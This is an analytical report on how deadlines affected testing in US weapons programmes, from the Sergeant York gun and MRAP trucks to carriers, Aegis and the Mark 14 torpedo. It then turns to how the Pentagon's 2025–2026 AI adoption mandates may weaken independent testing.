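The Army scheduled only two government tests before production. It put off trials of the gun's durability, performance in the cold and resistance to electromagnetic interference. It also would not find out before it started buying whether ordinary soldiers could maintain the gun or whether the gun would protect a larger force in battle.

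Both companies delivered prototypes so immature that the Army cancelled a planned 30-day demonstration. A later check showed that Ford had not corrected all the faults, but officials decided that it had made enough progress and approved production in May 1982. Test agencies then gave up on a long durability trial after three attempts to show that the prototype was ready for it.

The Army's summary for Congress understated the gun's problems in testing. Henry Connor (1984), a GAO official, told a Senate committee about a test in which the gun was supposed to fire 15,000 rounds and travel 4,000 miles. It fired about 3,600 rounds and travelled less than 300 miles, because time ran out and its subsystems kept failing. The summary noted only that there had been fewer test events than planned, so anyone relying on it would have missed the problem. This was much less serious than the falsification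 of V-22 aircraft maintenance records years later.

In early 1984 the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering refused to let the Army buy the third batch without solid results. A five-day trial that July was too short and unrealistic to be conclusive. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger then postponed further production until the Army completed a full set of tests. According to Time, the tests cost $54 million, and Congress agreed to release more money only if Weinberger certified that the gun met its specifications.

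The gun did fairly well in the developmental test, meeting 141 of 163 contract specifications. However, its power system ran for an average of 36 hours between failures, and the contract required 260. The operational test, from April to June 1985, was the first to try the gun in conditions resembling battle. In it, helicopters hovered beyond the gun's range and destroyed the forces it was supposed to protect. The Army wanted the gun to be available for use 90% of the time, but it was available 64% of the time at best, and perhaps only 33% counting delays for spare parts and paperwork.

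The verdict on the gun depended on who scored the test. An Army experimentation centre analysed more than 1,200 chances to engage an aircraft and concluded that the gun had been ineffective. A second Army agency excluded some of the trials because it judged that the aircraft in them had posed no threat. It decided that the gun had met its performance targets, but admitted that those targets were flawed. In its final assessment, the Army found the gun significantly better than its predecessor, the Vulcan, and dropped the warning about the targets. The Pentagon later defended this sequence, saying that the final assessment drew on fuller data and analysis. But DOT&E, which had been created in law two years earlier and had started work more recently, reviewed the same test and found the gun only marginally better than the Vulcan and unsuitable for combat.

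Weinberger accepted DOT&E's verdict and cancelled the programme on 27 August 1985. Ford had delivered 64 of the planned 614 guns, and the Pentagon had paid about $1.8 billion. Weinberger said cancellation would save $3 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985). But the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the government could have finished a large number of the guns for nearly what it cost to stop. It also reported that Weinberger still thought the gun better than anything the Army had against Soviet helicopters. If he was right, cancellation left soldiers with an older, less effective weapon against those helicopters. A realistic test in 1982 would have cost less and left more time to find an alternative.

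The rush nearly prevented independent testing in this case. The Army had made its first production decision before DOT&E existed, and the test took place because Weinberger chose to wait for it and Congress withheld money.

The compressed timetable does not fully explain the Sergeant York's problems either. The Army used almost the same strategy for its Multiple Launch Rocket System and fielded it in just over six years, only four months late. Unlike the Sergeant York, that weapon had no radar and did not have to hit moving targets. Its planners had also left time for a final operational test before full production, while the Sergeant York's planners had not.

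### The MRAP armoured vehicles

In February 2005, Marine commanders in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) vehicles, which could withstand mines and roadside bombs. These trucks sit high off the road and have a V-shaped hull that deflects blasts away from the crew. Marine headquarters downgraded the request to an ordinary one and decided that Humvees, the standard light vehicle, would be enough with extra armour.

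*Tell-Tale MRAPS* (Lamb, 2017) blames the Pentagon's bureaucracy for the lack of a large programme over the following two years. (A retired Marine who took part in the decisions disputes this and says the Corps did not stall.) Defense Secretary Robert Gates learned about the MRAP trucks by chance from a newspaper. By his own account, no senior civilian or military official supported a crash programme. In May 2007 he made the MRAP the Pentagon's highest-priority purchase.

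The order cut the time between tests and production but kept most of the tests. The Navy official in charge told the programme to move as fast as possible without skipping any required step, and DOT&E approved the test plan. GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008) describes how the Marine Corps gave contracts to nine companies and at first ordered just four vehicles from each. Testers began blowing up and driving these vehicles in March 2007. Later phases used stronger explosions and longer drives, and the size of each company's next order depended partly on its results. Even so, the Corps ordered thousands of vehicles before operational testing began that October, and thousands more before that testing ended.

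When the first trucks went to war, officials had good evidence that they protected their crews but much weaker evidence about everything else. Most of the models passed the first explosive tests. The driving tests revealed problems with reliability, handling and safety in every company's vehicles, some serious enough to make a truck unsuitable for certain missions. The Corps dropped one company that could not deliver its test vehicles on time and another whose vehicles did not meet the minimum standard. It bought more than 100 trucks from two other companies before finding faults that kept those trucks out of the field.

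Deliveries were very fast. Sullivan (2009) told Congress in *Defense Acquisitions* that companies had built 16,204 vehicles by July 2009 and that 13,848 were in Iraq and Afghanistan. Most of the more than 300 soldiers surveyed were satisfied with the vehicles, though they found them poorly suited to narrow streets and rough ground.

According to DOT&E's assessment in the Department of Defense's *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicles*, all six models protected their crews against the required threats, but two broke down too often to be suitable for combat. Army evaluators had rated all six suitable "with limitations", so the service again judged its own equipment more favorably than the independent office did. DOT&E accepted that the war had made the rush necessary, but pointed out that doing so little testing in advance had left few chances to improve the design before troops used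 it.

Engineers made some corrections quickly. In September 2008 the programme bought 822 trucks of a smaller, lighter model, and in July 2009 Gates ordered a new type made for Afghanistan's terrain. The difficulty of supporting so many designs took longer to fix. Each of the five main suppliers used its own parts and maintenance procedures, and GAO found that the Pentagon did not know what the fleet would cost to run.

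The number of lives the trucks saved is still disputed. The MRAP programme office once estimated it at up to 40,000, based on how many attacks there were and how many troops were inside the vehicles. This method probably counts many people who would have survived in a Humvee. A senior official later admitted that the estimate was too high, and new data put the number of lives saved in Afghanistan at more than 2,000, according to USA Today's *Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs*. Gates said that nobody could know the exact number but that it was certainly in the thousands.

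The economists Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas US Army Operations*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They compared Army units in Iraq as they switched from light to medium and then to heavy vehicles, which included MRAPs. Switching to medium vehicles reduced deaths in infantry units, at a cost of $1.1 million to $24.6 million per life saved. Switching from medium to heavy vehicles had no appreciable effect on deaths.

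Lamb replied that the study ignored the wounded. By 2008, 6% of troops in MRAPs had been killed or injured, against 22% in armoured Humvees. Franz Gayl, a civilian scientist who had pressed the Marine Corps to buy the trucks, added in *Incomplete Rohlfs–Sullivan Analysis of the Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles* (2013) that the economists had not considered what caused each death or which vehicle was involved. Rohlfs and Sullivan answered that counting deaths per attack is misleading, because vehicles can change where and how often the enemy attacks. For instance, a truck too wide for side streets may have to use the main road, where the bombs are.

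This is a fair point, but the economists' data are too thin to show that the trucks made no difference. Their study covered about a fifth of the Army's battalions in Iraq, and the heavy vehicles arrived when the fighting was already dying down. *The Cost-Effectiveness of the Army's Medium and Heavy Tactical Wheeled Vehicles* (Rohlfs and Sullivan, 2010) estimates that replacing 100 medium vehicles with 100 heavy ones in an infantry unit led to anywhere from about 0.05 fewer deaths a month to 0.15 more, depending on which other factors are controlled for. Because the estimate changes sign, it cannot rule out a useful benefit, but it makes a figure like 40,000 very hard to believe.

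The case for hurrying holds even if MRAPs would have saved far fewer lives than supporters claimed. A Senate speech in the Congressional Record (2007) claimed that they would have saved at least 207 of the 309 Americans killed by roadside bombs so far that year, or more than 30 a month. If the true number was a tenth of that, or about three a month, waiting a year for the full set of tests would still have meant about 36 more deaths. The faults that testers found late mostly made trucks break down or get stuck. By the same reasoning, the two-year delay before 2007 may have done more harm than all the testing shortcuts that followed.

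Some critics had expected worse results. *Of IEDs and MRAPs (2007)*, an October briefing, warned that MRAP trucks might make missions harder and even raise casualties, and that nobody had produced the analysis to justify mass production. It was partly right about missions, since the trucks struggled off-road.

### Why the MRAP fared better

The MRAP's designers knew the basic idea worked, because armies in Africa had used such vehicles since the 1970s. The Sergeant York used proven parts, but nobody had made them work together as a gun. The M16 was a good rifle until the Army changed its powder, and the missile defence interceptor had never flown in the form that MDA deployed. In the last three cases, officials relied on evidence about something slightly different from what they were buying.

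The truck's main job was also narrow and easy to test. Testers could set off a bomb under an MRAP and learn a good deal about whether its crew would have survived. The Sergeant York had to find, identify and hit an evasive helicopter while keeping up with tanks. A missile interceptor has to pick out a warhead from decoys and debris in space, and each test takes months to prepare. When the task is harder and there are fewer tests, it is much easier to be too optimistic about whether a weapon works.

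The MRAP programme also produced test results sooner. About eight months passed between the approval of MRAP production and the first operational test. The gap was almost three years for the Sergeant York, and missile defence was in service for two years before its deployed interceptor hit a target. The Marine Corps could act on what it learned because it had several suppliers and had started with small orders. Missile defence had only one interceptor programme, and the agency had usually built more of the same interceptors by the time tests revealed a fault.

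Fast feedback alone did not ensure that faults were fixed. Soldiers in Vietnam found out within weeks that their rifles jammed, but the officials who could have fixed the ammunition had reasons to blame the soldiers. With the MRAP, Gates had a large stake in the trucks working, the test office was independent and there was plenty of money for repairs. Delay also did real harm regardless of anyone's order, because bombs were killing troops every week.

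Four cases are too few to show how often rushed programmes fail. Auditors and congressional committees spend more time on programmes in trouble, so successes like the rocket launcher are easy to overlook. Programmes without deadlines also fail. But in all four cases, testers or engineers found important faults before the weapon was in wide use. Officials facing deadlines had this information and went ahead, and the danger of waiting clearly justified that decision only for the MRAP.

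## What happened when new technology came in gradually?

Between the world wars, the US Navy took about twenty years to learn how to use aircraft carriers. In the 1970s it developed Aegis, a system that defends ships against air attack, by building and testing one small part at a time. Both are good examples of gradual integration. But the Navy also developed its Mark 14 submarine torpedo without a deadline, and the torpedo still had three serious faults when the US entered World War II. Correcting them took 21 months.

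### Aircraft carriers between the wars

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships but let the American and Japanese navies each turn two unfinished battle cruisers into very large aircraft carriers. At the time, neither navy had flown an aircraft from its own carrier. The first American carrier, USS *Langley*, was a converted coal ship that the Navy used for experiments.

With so few ships, officers began with war games. Van Tol (1997), in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, describes how Admiral William Sims, president of the Naval War College, wanted the games' rules to match real data. So the college's staff exchanged letters with pilots and with the Bureau of Aeronautics, which bought the Navy's aircraft and trained its aviators. Players found that a carrier strikes in pulses, so the number of aircraft it can have in the air at once matters a great deal, and that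 it should strike first and aim for the enemy's carriers. By 1923 the Navy was using these ideas to plan exercises and design ships, and the college was changing its rules as results came back. Friedman (2018), in *Winning a Future War*, argues that the games made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution, because they let officers try ideas that they could not try in full-scale exercises.

In October 1925 Captain Joseph Reeves, who had run the college's tactics department, took command of the fleet's aircraft squadrons. He was surprised to find that *Langley* had never had more than six planes in the air at once. According to Wildenberg (2005), in *Midway*, this was because the crew had copied the British procedure, which required an empty deck for every landing. Sailors had to take each plane below on a lift before the next one could land. Under Reeves the crew began to park the planes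 on the deck instead. A plane that failed to stop could then hit the parked ones, so the crew put up a crash barrier. In June 1926 the Bureau of Aeronautics reported that the barrier worked, according to a Navy chronology on the website HistoryCentral. *Langley* could keep 16 planes in the air by February 1926 and 22 a year later. In April 1928 it left San Diego with 42 planes on board.

This progress made larger experiments possible. MacDonald points out in *Flattops in the War Games* that the Navy's first four annual fleet exercises had no real carrier. *Langley* joined the exercises in March 1925. In January 1929 USS *Saratoga*, one of the converted battle cruisers, launched 83 planes in a mock raid on the Panama Canal. The Navy then put *Saratoga* and its sister ship *Lexington* on opposite sides in the annual exercises. The carrier that struck first won repeatedly, so finding the enemy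 quickly became essential, and aviators asked for a fast plane that could both search and bomb. The Bureau of Aeronautics eventually gave them the SBD dive-bomber. Japanese carriers had no scouting squadrons, and they carried 63 planes on average, against 72 on American carriers, because their crews did not park aircraft on deck. Wildenberg thinks these differences in method contributed greatly to the American victory at Midway in June 1942.

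The Navy also made flying a sensible choice for an ambitious officer. In 1926 Congress reserved command of carriers for qualified aviators and air observers. Admiral William Moffett ran the Bureau of Aeronautics from 1921 until his death in 1933, long enough to protect Reeves from interference and help younger aviators win promotion. Stephen Rosen's theory requires this sort of career path. In Britain most naval flyers had moved to the Royal Air Force, where promotion depended on a belief in strategic bombing.

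The British and Japanese also committed themselves to a design too early, building large carriers with more than one flight deck before they had much experience operating carriers. The Japanese had to rebuild two of theirs in the mid-1930s. The British could not afford replacements, and van Tol writes that their navy was left "learning the wrong lessons from the wrong ships". The Americans were partly lucky. They had stopped exchanging information with the British by 1922, so they probably never saw the plans for the double flight deck. In 1927 a Navy board recommended five small carriers whose design proved unsatisfactory, but the Navy built only one, USS *Ranger*.

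Carrier aviation developed under some outside pressure. General Billy Mitchell, an Army airman, publicly argued that aircraft had made battleships obsolete, and van Tol believes that Mitchell and sympathetic members of Congress pushed the Navy to try its ideas at sea by the mid-1920s. The work was still unfinished when war came. Van Tol found no record that the War College studied the use of several carriers together in the 1930s, and dates the mature idea of an independent carrier strike force to 1944. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* (2026) describes carrier aviation as fragile at the start of the war and credits combat with much of its later success. Two decades of patient trials gave the Navy good aircraft, senior officers who understood them, and practised crews, but it still had to learn a lot by fighting.

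### Aegis

Aegis combines radar, computers and missiles to detect and shoot down aircraft and missiles that threaten a ship. Wayne Meyer, the naval officer who managed its development, had worked on earlier missile systems and seen them fail. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Aegis BMD*, the developers of those earlier systems had done too little testing, tried to answer too many questions in a single test, and connected parts that did not work together. The Navy then had to pay for large repair programmes. When one test has many aims, engineers learn little from a failure, because any of several parts may have caused it.

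Meyer's rule was "Build a little, test a little, learn a lot." Defense Media Network recounts that programmers wrote the software in parts small enough to test separately. Each part had to work before engineers could connect it to the others. *The "Father of Aegis"*, an article from the US military's media service, DVIDS, adds that nobody could change the hardware or software until engineers fully understood what the change would do.

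Engineers first assembled the whole Aegis system on land, at a site in Moorestown, New Jersey, nicknamed the "cornfield cruiser". There they could find faults in the connections between radar, computers and displays without taking a warship out of service. In 1973 the Navy installed the first engineering model on a test ship, USS *Norton Sound*, to see how it performed at sea. Defense Media Network's *U.S. Navy Missile Defense* reports that Meyer took charge of the missile two years after taking charge of the rest of Aegis, and in 1974 became responsible for connecting all the ship's weapons and sensors. From then on, if the radar and missile teams blamed each other for a fault, the same person would hear both sides. This fits Magula's finding that innovations last when one organisation controls all the pieces that must change together.

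The Navy commissioned the first Aegis cruiser, USS *Ticonderoga*, in January 1983. Aegis had been tested for years by then, but critics doubted that the tests had been hard enough. A month later, GAO's *Status of the CG-47 Cruiser and DDG-51 Destroyer Shipbuilding Programs* (1983) reported that the Navy still needed to modify a target before it could test Aegis fully. GAO's *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* (1983) reported to Congress that the Pentagon was fielding major weapons with little or no knowledge of how they would really perform, because it was short of aerial targets and equipment to simulate enemy jamming.

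In one set of Navy tests described by the research firm Forecast International, the cruiser *Ticonderoga* destroyed 10 of 11 target drones. The drone it missed was one of four that attacked at once. It got past the cruiser towards a point in the sea that represented an oil supply ship. Navy officials said Aegis had not detected it because it flew across the beams of several jammers and through heavy chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. That may well be right, but Soviet pilots would have used jammers and chaff too, so the miss still revealed a weakness that would matter in war.

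Eleven drones is also a very small sample. If Aegis could hit only 70% of such targets, and each shot was independent of the others, it would still have hit at least 10 of 11 about 11% of the time. The result made it unlikely that the system was very poor, but its true success rate could still have been anywhere in a wide range.

In January 1985, almost two years after *Ticonderoga* entered service, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had complied with GAO's recommendation on the target. According to Time, GAO later reviewed the tests of six weapons, including Aegis, and found that in every case the test agencies had reported findings that did not fit the evidence. GAO judged the new DOT&E a failure.

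None of these tests addressed the cause of the most serious accident involving Aegis. In July 1988 another Aegis cruiser, USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. A Navy investigation concluded that the equipment had worked as designed and that the crew, under stress, had misread what it showed them. Meyer's method was very good for finding out whether the parts of a machine worked together, but finding out how a frightened crew would use the machine also required testing people under pressure.

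### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Navy's torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, developed the Mark 14 torpedo in the 1930s for the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the Navy's weapons. The station had held a monopoly on developing and making torpedoes since 1923, and it also decided whether the Mark 14 worked.

Nobody hurried Newport, but it tested very little, partly because of money. A history published by the Naval Submarine League puts the Navy's average budget from 1923 to 1934 at less than $350 million a year, and the price of one torpedo at about $10,000, as much as a fighter plane without its engine. Few officers wanted to destroy one in a test. According to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*, the Navy replaced the explosive with water for practice shots. The torpedo pumped out the water at the end of its run so that it would float and the Navy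 could recover it. The Navy also set it to pass well below the target ship to avoid damaging the hull. These trials could not show whether the torpedo would explode. Because every torpedo was supposed to go under the target, the Navy also failed to notice that they tended to run too deep.

Newport fired two live shots with the new magnetic exploder, both at an old submarine. One torpedo sank it and the other passed underneath without exploding. Two shots are almost useless for measuring reliability. An exploder that works 80% of the time would produce exactly one success in two shots 32% of the time, as would one that works only 20% of the time. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* nonetheless defends this record by noting that the bureau later accepted a 50% success rate when it moved another new fuse into production.

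A hundred live torpedoes would have cost about $1 million, or roughly 0.3% of one year's naval budget, so a lack of money is a weak excuse for testing only two.

The Mark 14's depth error was the first fault to be found. Newport's own tests in October 1941 suggested that the torpedo ran four feet deeper than its setting, but the bureau did not tell the submarine commands at the time. After the United States entered the war in December, crews reported torpedoes passing under their targets. The bureau ordered more tests, which again showed a four-foot error, and informed the submarine force in general at the end of April 1942. On 20 June, submariners in Australia fired torpedoes through a fishing net and measured the depth of the holes. One torpedo set for ten feet cut the net at 25 feet. The submariners estimated that the torpedoes usually ran about 11 feet too deep.

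The bureau criticised their method. It agreed to investigate only after Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, intervened, and in August 1942 it accepted that the error was about ten feet. It quickly issued temporary instructions and sent out repair kits late that year. However, the Naval Submarine League's history also says that crews began to receive the permanent change to the depth sensor only in the second half of 1943.

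The real warhead was heavier than the practice head, which made the torpedo sink a little. The larger error came from the depth sensor, which measured water pressure. Water rushing past a fast torpedo presses on it less than still water would, so the sensor registered too little pressure, as if the torpedo were too shallow, and the torpedo steered down. Newport missed this because its depth recorder also measured pressure, in a part of the torpedo where the flow reduced it by almost the same amount. The recorder and the sensor therefore agreed on the wrong depth. A check in a tank of still water would not have found the fault either, because it appeared only at speed. A hole in a fishing net shows the true depth because it does not rely on a pressure reading.

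The magnetic exploder was meant to set off the warhead beneath a ship's keel, where it would do the most damage. It responded to the way a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. That disturbance is easy to detect where the field points steeply downwards, as it does at Newport, but much harder to detect near the equator, where American submarines were fighting. Some torpedoes exploded too early and others didn't explode at all. The British and German navies had the same trouble and gave up their magnetic exploders fairly quickly. The Bureau of Ordnance at first denied the problem, then issued complicated instructions for adjusting the exploder to different latitudes.

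The captain of USS *Sargo* switched off the exploders on his first war patrol, in December 1941, and got into considerable trouble for it. Others were more discreet. According to the naval reference site NavWeaps, many captains left port with the exploder switched on, as ordered, and switched it off once they were out of sight of land. This helped their crews but gave the bureau less evidence against the exploder. On 24 June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines to disable it. *H-008-3*, from the Navy's official Naval History and Heritage Command, says that Charles Lockwood, who commanded the fleet's submarines, had asked for the order, citing captains' reports and decoded Japanese messages about premature explosions. Submarines based in Australia followed in December. The magnetic exploder had some successes, and may have helped to sink a large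 share of the ships lost to American submarines before it was abandoned.

Once torpedoes ran at the right depth and crews relied on the simple contact exploder, many torpedoes hit ships squarely without exploding. In July 1943 USS *Tinosa* fired eleven duds under nearly perfect conditions (Zimmerman, 2013). In August Lockwood had crews fire live torpedoes at an underwater cliff in Hawaii and drop dummy warheads onto a steel plate. They found that a direct hit bent the pins guiding the firing mechanism, which could then miss the caps it was supposed to strike. Glancing hits were gentler and worked more often. Newport had copied the mechanism from a torpedo that ran at 33.5 knots, and at the newer torpedo's 46.3 knots the forces in a direct hit were almost twice as great. Workshops at Pearl Harbor made a lighter firing block out of aluminium, and crews had a working exploder by September 1943.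 The bureau responded promptly this time, but Pearl Harbor had already found a solution.

Each of the three faults hid the next. A torpedo that ran too deep never struck the hull, so it could not test the contact exploder. This partly excuses the bureau, since even a willing investigator would have needed to solve the problems in order. The historian Clay Blair, whom Zimmerman quotes, wrote that men in the field had found and fixed every fault "over the stubborn opposition of the Bureau of Ordnance". The Naval Submarine League's history calls such accounts exaggerated, because submariners played down Newport's help, but it also describes Newport as secretive, arrogant and cut off from outside engineers. The German navy had nearly identical torpedo faults and court-martialled four senior officers over them.

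### The seven cases compared

| Case | Source of the deadline | Independence of the tester | Defects known before fielding | Time to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interwar carriers | None, though airpower advocates applied public pressure | Moderate: the War College and the fleet tried out the bureau's aircraft | Few planes in the air at once; great danger from a first strike | About 2½ years to go from 6 planes in the air to 42 on board; tactics for large carrier forces took until 1944 |
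| Aegis | The programme's own schedule | Limited: mainly the Navy's own testers, with GAO as an outside critic | No adequate target for a full test | Almost 2 years to comply with GAO's advice on the target |
| Mark 14 torpedo | None | None: Newport designed, built and tested it | None recognised; a small depth error suspected shortly before the war | 21 months of war |
| Missile defence | The President, then a defence secretary | DOT&E was independent but could only advise | Missed in 3 of 8 early attempts; the deployed form had not flown | 2 years to a first hit; redesign continues after more than 20 |
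| M16 rifle | A general's urgent wartime request | None: the Army and the manufacturer ran the tests | New powder made it fire too fast | About 3 years from the change of powder |
| Sergeant York | Dates in the Army's contract | Army agencies at first, DOT&E at the end | Poor reliability; prototypes not ready for full tests | Never; cancelled after about 3 years of production |
| MRAP | A defence secretary, in wartime | DOT&E approved the plan and reviewed the results | Problems with reliability, handling and safety | Months for some faults; over a year for lighter models |

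The times in the last column are hard to compare directly. Changing a gunpowder or a firing pin is much simpler than redesigning an interceptor, so a longer time does not always mean officials tried less hard. The times also start from different points, because investigators discovered some faults years after designers had created them.

The slow programmes in the table did not always do better than the hurried ones. Carriers and Aegis came in slowly and turned out fairly well, and three of the four hurried programmes had serious trouble. But the Mark 14 torpedo was slow and failed badly, while the MRAP was very fast and did its main job. "Slow" is also a poor description of the work on *Langley*. Reeves and the crew raised the number of planes in the air from 6 to 22 in about 16 months, which is less time than the Navy needed to fix the Mark 14 during the war.

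The most useful comparison is between carriers and the Mark 14 torpedo. The same navy developed both in the same decades, with little money and no deadline. Hone, Friedman and Mandeles (2011) point out in *Innovation in Carrier Aviation* that officers in both responsible bureaus came from the fleet and returned to it, so the torpedo's troubles cannot be blamed on desk officers who had never been to sea. However, the Bureau of Aeronautics bought most of its aircraft from private companies, while the fleet and the War College tried out its ideas. The General Board, a panel that advised the Secretary of the Navy, questioned the reasoning behind new ships. Someone who thought the aviators were wrong had several places to show it, while someone who doubted the torpedo had to persuade the people at Newport who had designed it.

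Organisation may explain only part of the difference, though. A crew that tries a new way of parking planes sees the result the same afternoon and can use the planes again the next day, whereas a proper test of a torpedo destroys it. The aviators might have tested less if each test had destroyed an aircraft.

A shortage of money encouraged aviators to experiment in war games, which cost almost nothing, but gave Newport a reason to avoid the only tests that could have revealed the faults in its torpedoes. The MRAP, a later case, had plenty of money for repairs, so its good result may owe as much to its budget as to its testing.

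War complicates the comparison further. It can justify a rush, as it did for the MRAP, but it is also the most demanding test a weapon can face. US submariners probably fired more live torpedoes at enemy ships in December 1941 than the navy had fired for any purpose in its history. A peacetime programme may have a clean record only because its weapon has not yet been used in combat. If the country had stayed at peace until the Mark 14 was obsolete, historians might now describe that torpedo as a model of patient development.

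Leaders also tend to hurry when they feel threatened, and a threat affects other things, such as budgets and how many faults troops will tolerate. The technology also varied in maturity, from the MRAP's proven hull to the experimental missile interceptor. Even the Sergeant York and the Army's rocket launcher, which had nearly the same timetable, differed in difficulty and in the time left for a final test, so comparing them does not isolate a single cause.

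Finally, failures are over-represented in what historians and auditors write. Suppose that 20% of rushed programmes fail, and that historians and auditors cover 90% of the failures but only 10% of the successes. Out of 100 programmes, readers would hear about 18 failures and 8 successes, and conclude that 69% of rushed programmes fail. The actual failure rate is unknown, but rushing was common, and many rushed weapons never became famous. GAO's *Production Of Some Major Weapon Systems Began With Only Limited Operational Test* (1985) found that when the Pentagon developed and produced a major weapon at the same time, it typically started production before the most important operational tests.

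Writers also choose cases that suit their argument. The National Interest's *Naval History's Hidden Lesson* (2024), for example, reviews a book on the Navy's overambitious steam engines and uses it to call for a return to Meyer's methods. A writer arguing for more urgency could instead cite the two years that Marines waited for the MRAP.

Seven cases can disprove a general rule. The Mark 14 shows that time without realistic tests does not make a weapon reliable, and the MRAP shows that a hurried programme can test well enough to be worth the risk. The cases also show in detail how a fault can survive, for instance when the instrument that checks a torpedo has the same error as the torpedo. They cannot show how often deadlines cause failures, or how much a deadline contributed to any one failure, because the programmes differed in at least five important ways and no two differed in only one.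 All seven programmes were American. Only Aegis and missile defence relied heavily on software, so the cases are weak evidence about systems that a supplier can change every few weeks.

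## What do the American AI mandates of 2025 and 2026 change?

American leaders ordered faster adoption of AI in several steps. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, and in November he announced a new system for buying weapons. On 9 January 2026 he told the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force, able to use new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), an AI order that also covers the intelligence agencies.

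The missile defence deadlines each had one date, and the pressure could ease afterwards. The 30-day target applies again each time a supplier releases a model. If Diane Vaughan was right that people gradually get used to departures from a standard, a repeating deadline gives them more opportunities to do so. It also gives them more opportunities to correct mistakes, since a new model will soon replace a faulty one.

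### The acquisition reform of November 2025

Hegseth made the general case for speed in a speech at the National War College. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said, according to Military Times. He announced that "portfolio acquisition executives" would replace the programme executive officers who had run the Pentagon's purchases, and he renamed the purchasing system the Warfighting Acquisition System.

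Acquisition risk is the chance that a purchase wastes money or arrives late. Operational risk is the chance that troops die or lose a battle, perhaps because they lack something they need. Hegseth's trade makes sense when officials can accept more acquisition risk without adding operational risk. If the Pentagon pays two companies to build rival jammers, knowing that one will probably fail, it may waste money but get a working jammer sooner. The MRAP programme did much the same by starting with nine companies. But a fault that nobody looks for before production becomes an operational risk once the weapon reaches troops. The Army took an acquisition risk when it changed the M16's gunpowder, and the change contributed to rifles jamming in combat in Vietnam.

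Hegseth was right that the old rules needed work. In December 2025 GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with good practice in product development, such as involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds, using detailed digital models of the product and asking users for feedback throughout. The policies for major programmes and for the middle tier, which together account for most spending on weapons, largely lacked these practices. Any of them could save time and help find more faults, so the Pentagon had a way to speed up testing without weakening it, but was slow to use it. In a letter to Hegseth released in August 2026, Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and other members of the armed services committees complained that the Pentagon and the services had not addressed any of GAO's 13 recommendations (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

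### What the January memorandum rewards

The Pentagon issued the AI order as a six-page memorandum to senior leaders and commanders (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth describes military AI as a race that the United States leads but could lose. He argues that the country has better models, more computing power, more private capital and more combat data than its rivals, but that rules written for older technology keep the armed forces from using these advantages.

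The memorandum starts seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, GenAI.mil, gives the Pentagon's three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents to help commanders with tasks from planning a campaign to carrying out an attack. Each project has one leader, who reports progress monthly and had six months to show a first result to users. Every service, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to name at least three more projects that would follow the same approach.

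Hegseth directs the Chief Digital and AI Office to agree a schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". Strictly, this requires the ability to deploy a model in 30 days, not the deployment of every model. But he also makes this ability a "primary procurement criterion", so a supplier that wants more time for military tests will look worse than one that does not.

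His reason is that the Pentagon cannot rely on models that are "months or years old" when newer ones are smarter and more robust. That is often true, and an old model may keep faults that its supplier has already fixed. But a new model can fail at a task the old one did well, so it needs regression testing. The 30-day target is the same for a model that summarises letters and a model that recommends targets. Offices can meet it by persuading suppliers to let them test before the public release, which would be an improvement, or by accepting the supplier's own test results, which takes less effort. How much a tester could learn in 30 days depends mainly on how rare the dangerous failures are.

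Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", Hegseth tells officials to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification", among other things. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that testing is itself one of the policies in the way, though the order could also be read as telling officials to remove whatever holds up testing, such as a shortage of test ranges. An official who sees testing as a blocker will expect to have to justify requesting another trial but not skipping one.

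Hegseth also wants officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". In the earlier rule, this raises D, the harm from delay, for every system, even software that schedules office work.

The under secretary for research and engineering must set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements, such as the department's rule requiring a plan for regression testing, and pass other obstacles to more senior officials. It cannot waive tests required by law. Because few of those tests apply automatically to the software acquisition route, which much military AI goes through, the board has more power over AI than over hardware such as tanks.

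A programme manager who wants to drop a pointless form can now ask the board for a waiver and will get an answer within about a month. But managers may also find it easier to ask for a waiver than to fix a fault before a test. The memorandum does not require the board to consult testers, publish its decisions or check later whether a waived requirement would have found a problem. If the board recorded the results of such checks, the Pentagon could learn which of its rules are useless.

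The Chief Digital and AI Office must rank projects "by speed and impact" and report monthly to the deputy secretary and the under secretary. Speed is easy to measure every month, but a planning tool's effect on a military operation may not be clear for years, so the rankings are likely to reflect mainly speed, at least at first. A project leader can move up by finding a quicker way to do the work, choosing an easier task, or putting off a trial that might go badly.

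Decisions about which AI systems to fund or drop will depend "principally" on measures of usage and mission impact. This could help testing, because people tend to abandon tools that do not work, and a programme that nobody uses should lose its money. But usage is a poor measure of reliability. If an analyst has to ask a model the same question three times to get a sensible answer, that counts as three uses. Staff may also use a tool because their commander wants high usage figures. Mission impact is a better measure if it includes the damage done by errors, but Hegseth did not ask for that. He left the definition to the Chief Digital and AI Office, and none of the measures he listed counts failures.

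Commanders have a further incentive to use AI. If an exercise does not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems, the Pentagon's director of cost assessment will review its budget. More practice with AI should reveal more faults, as the Navy's exercises did for carriers. The prospect of a review may also lead a commander to add an AI tool just to protect the exercise.

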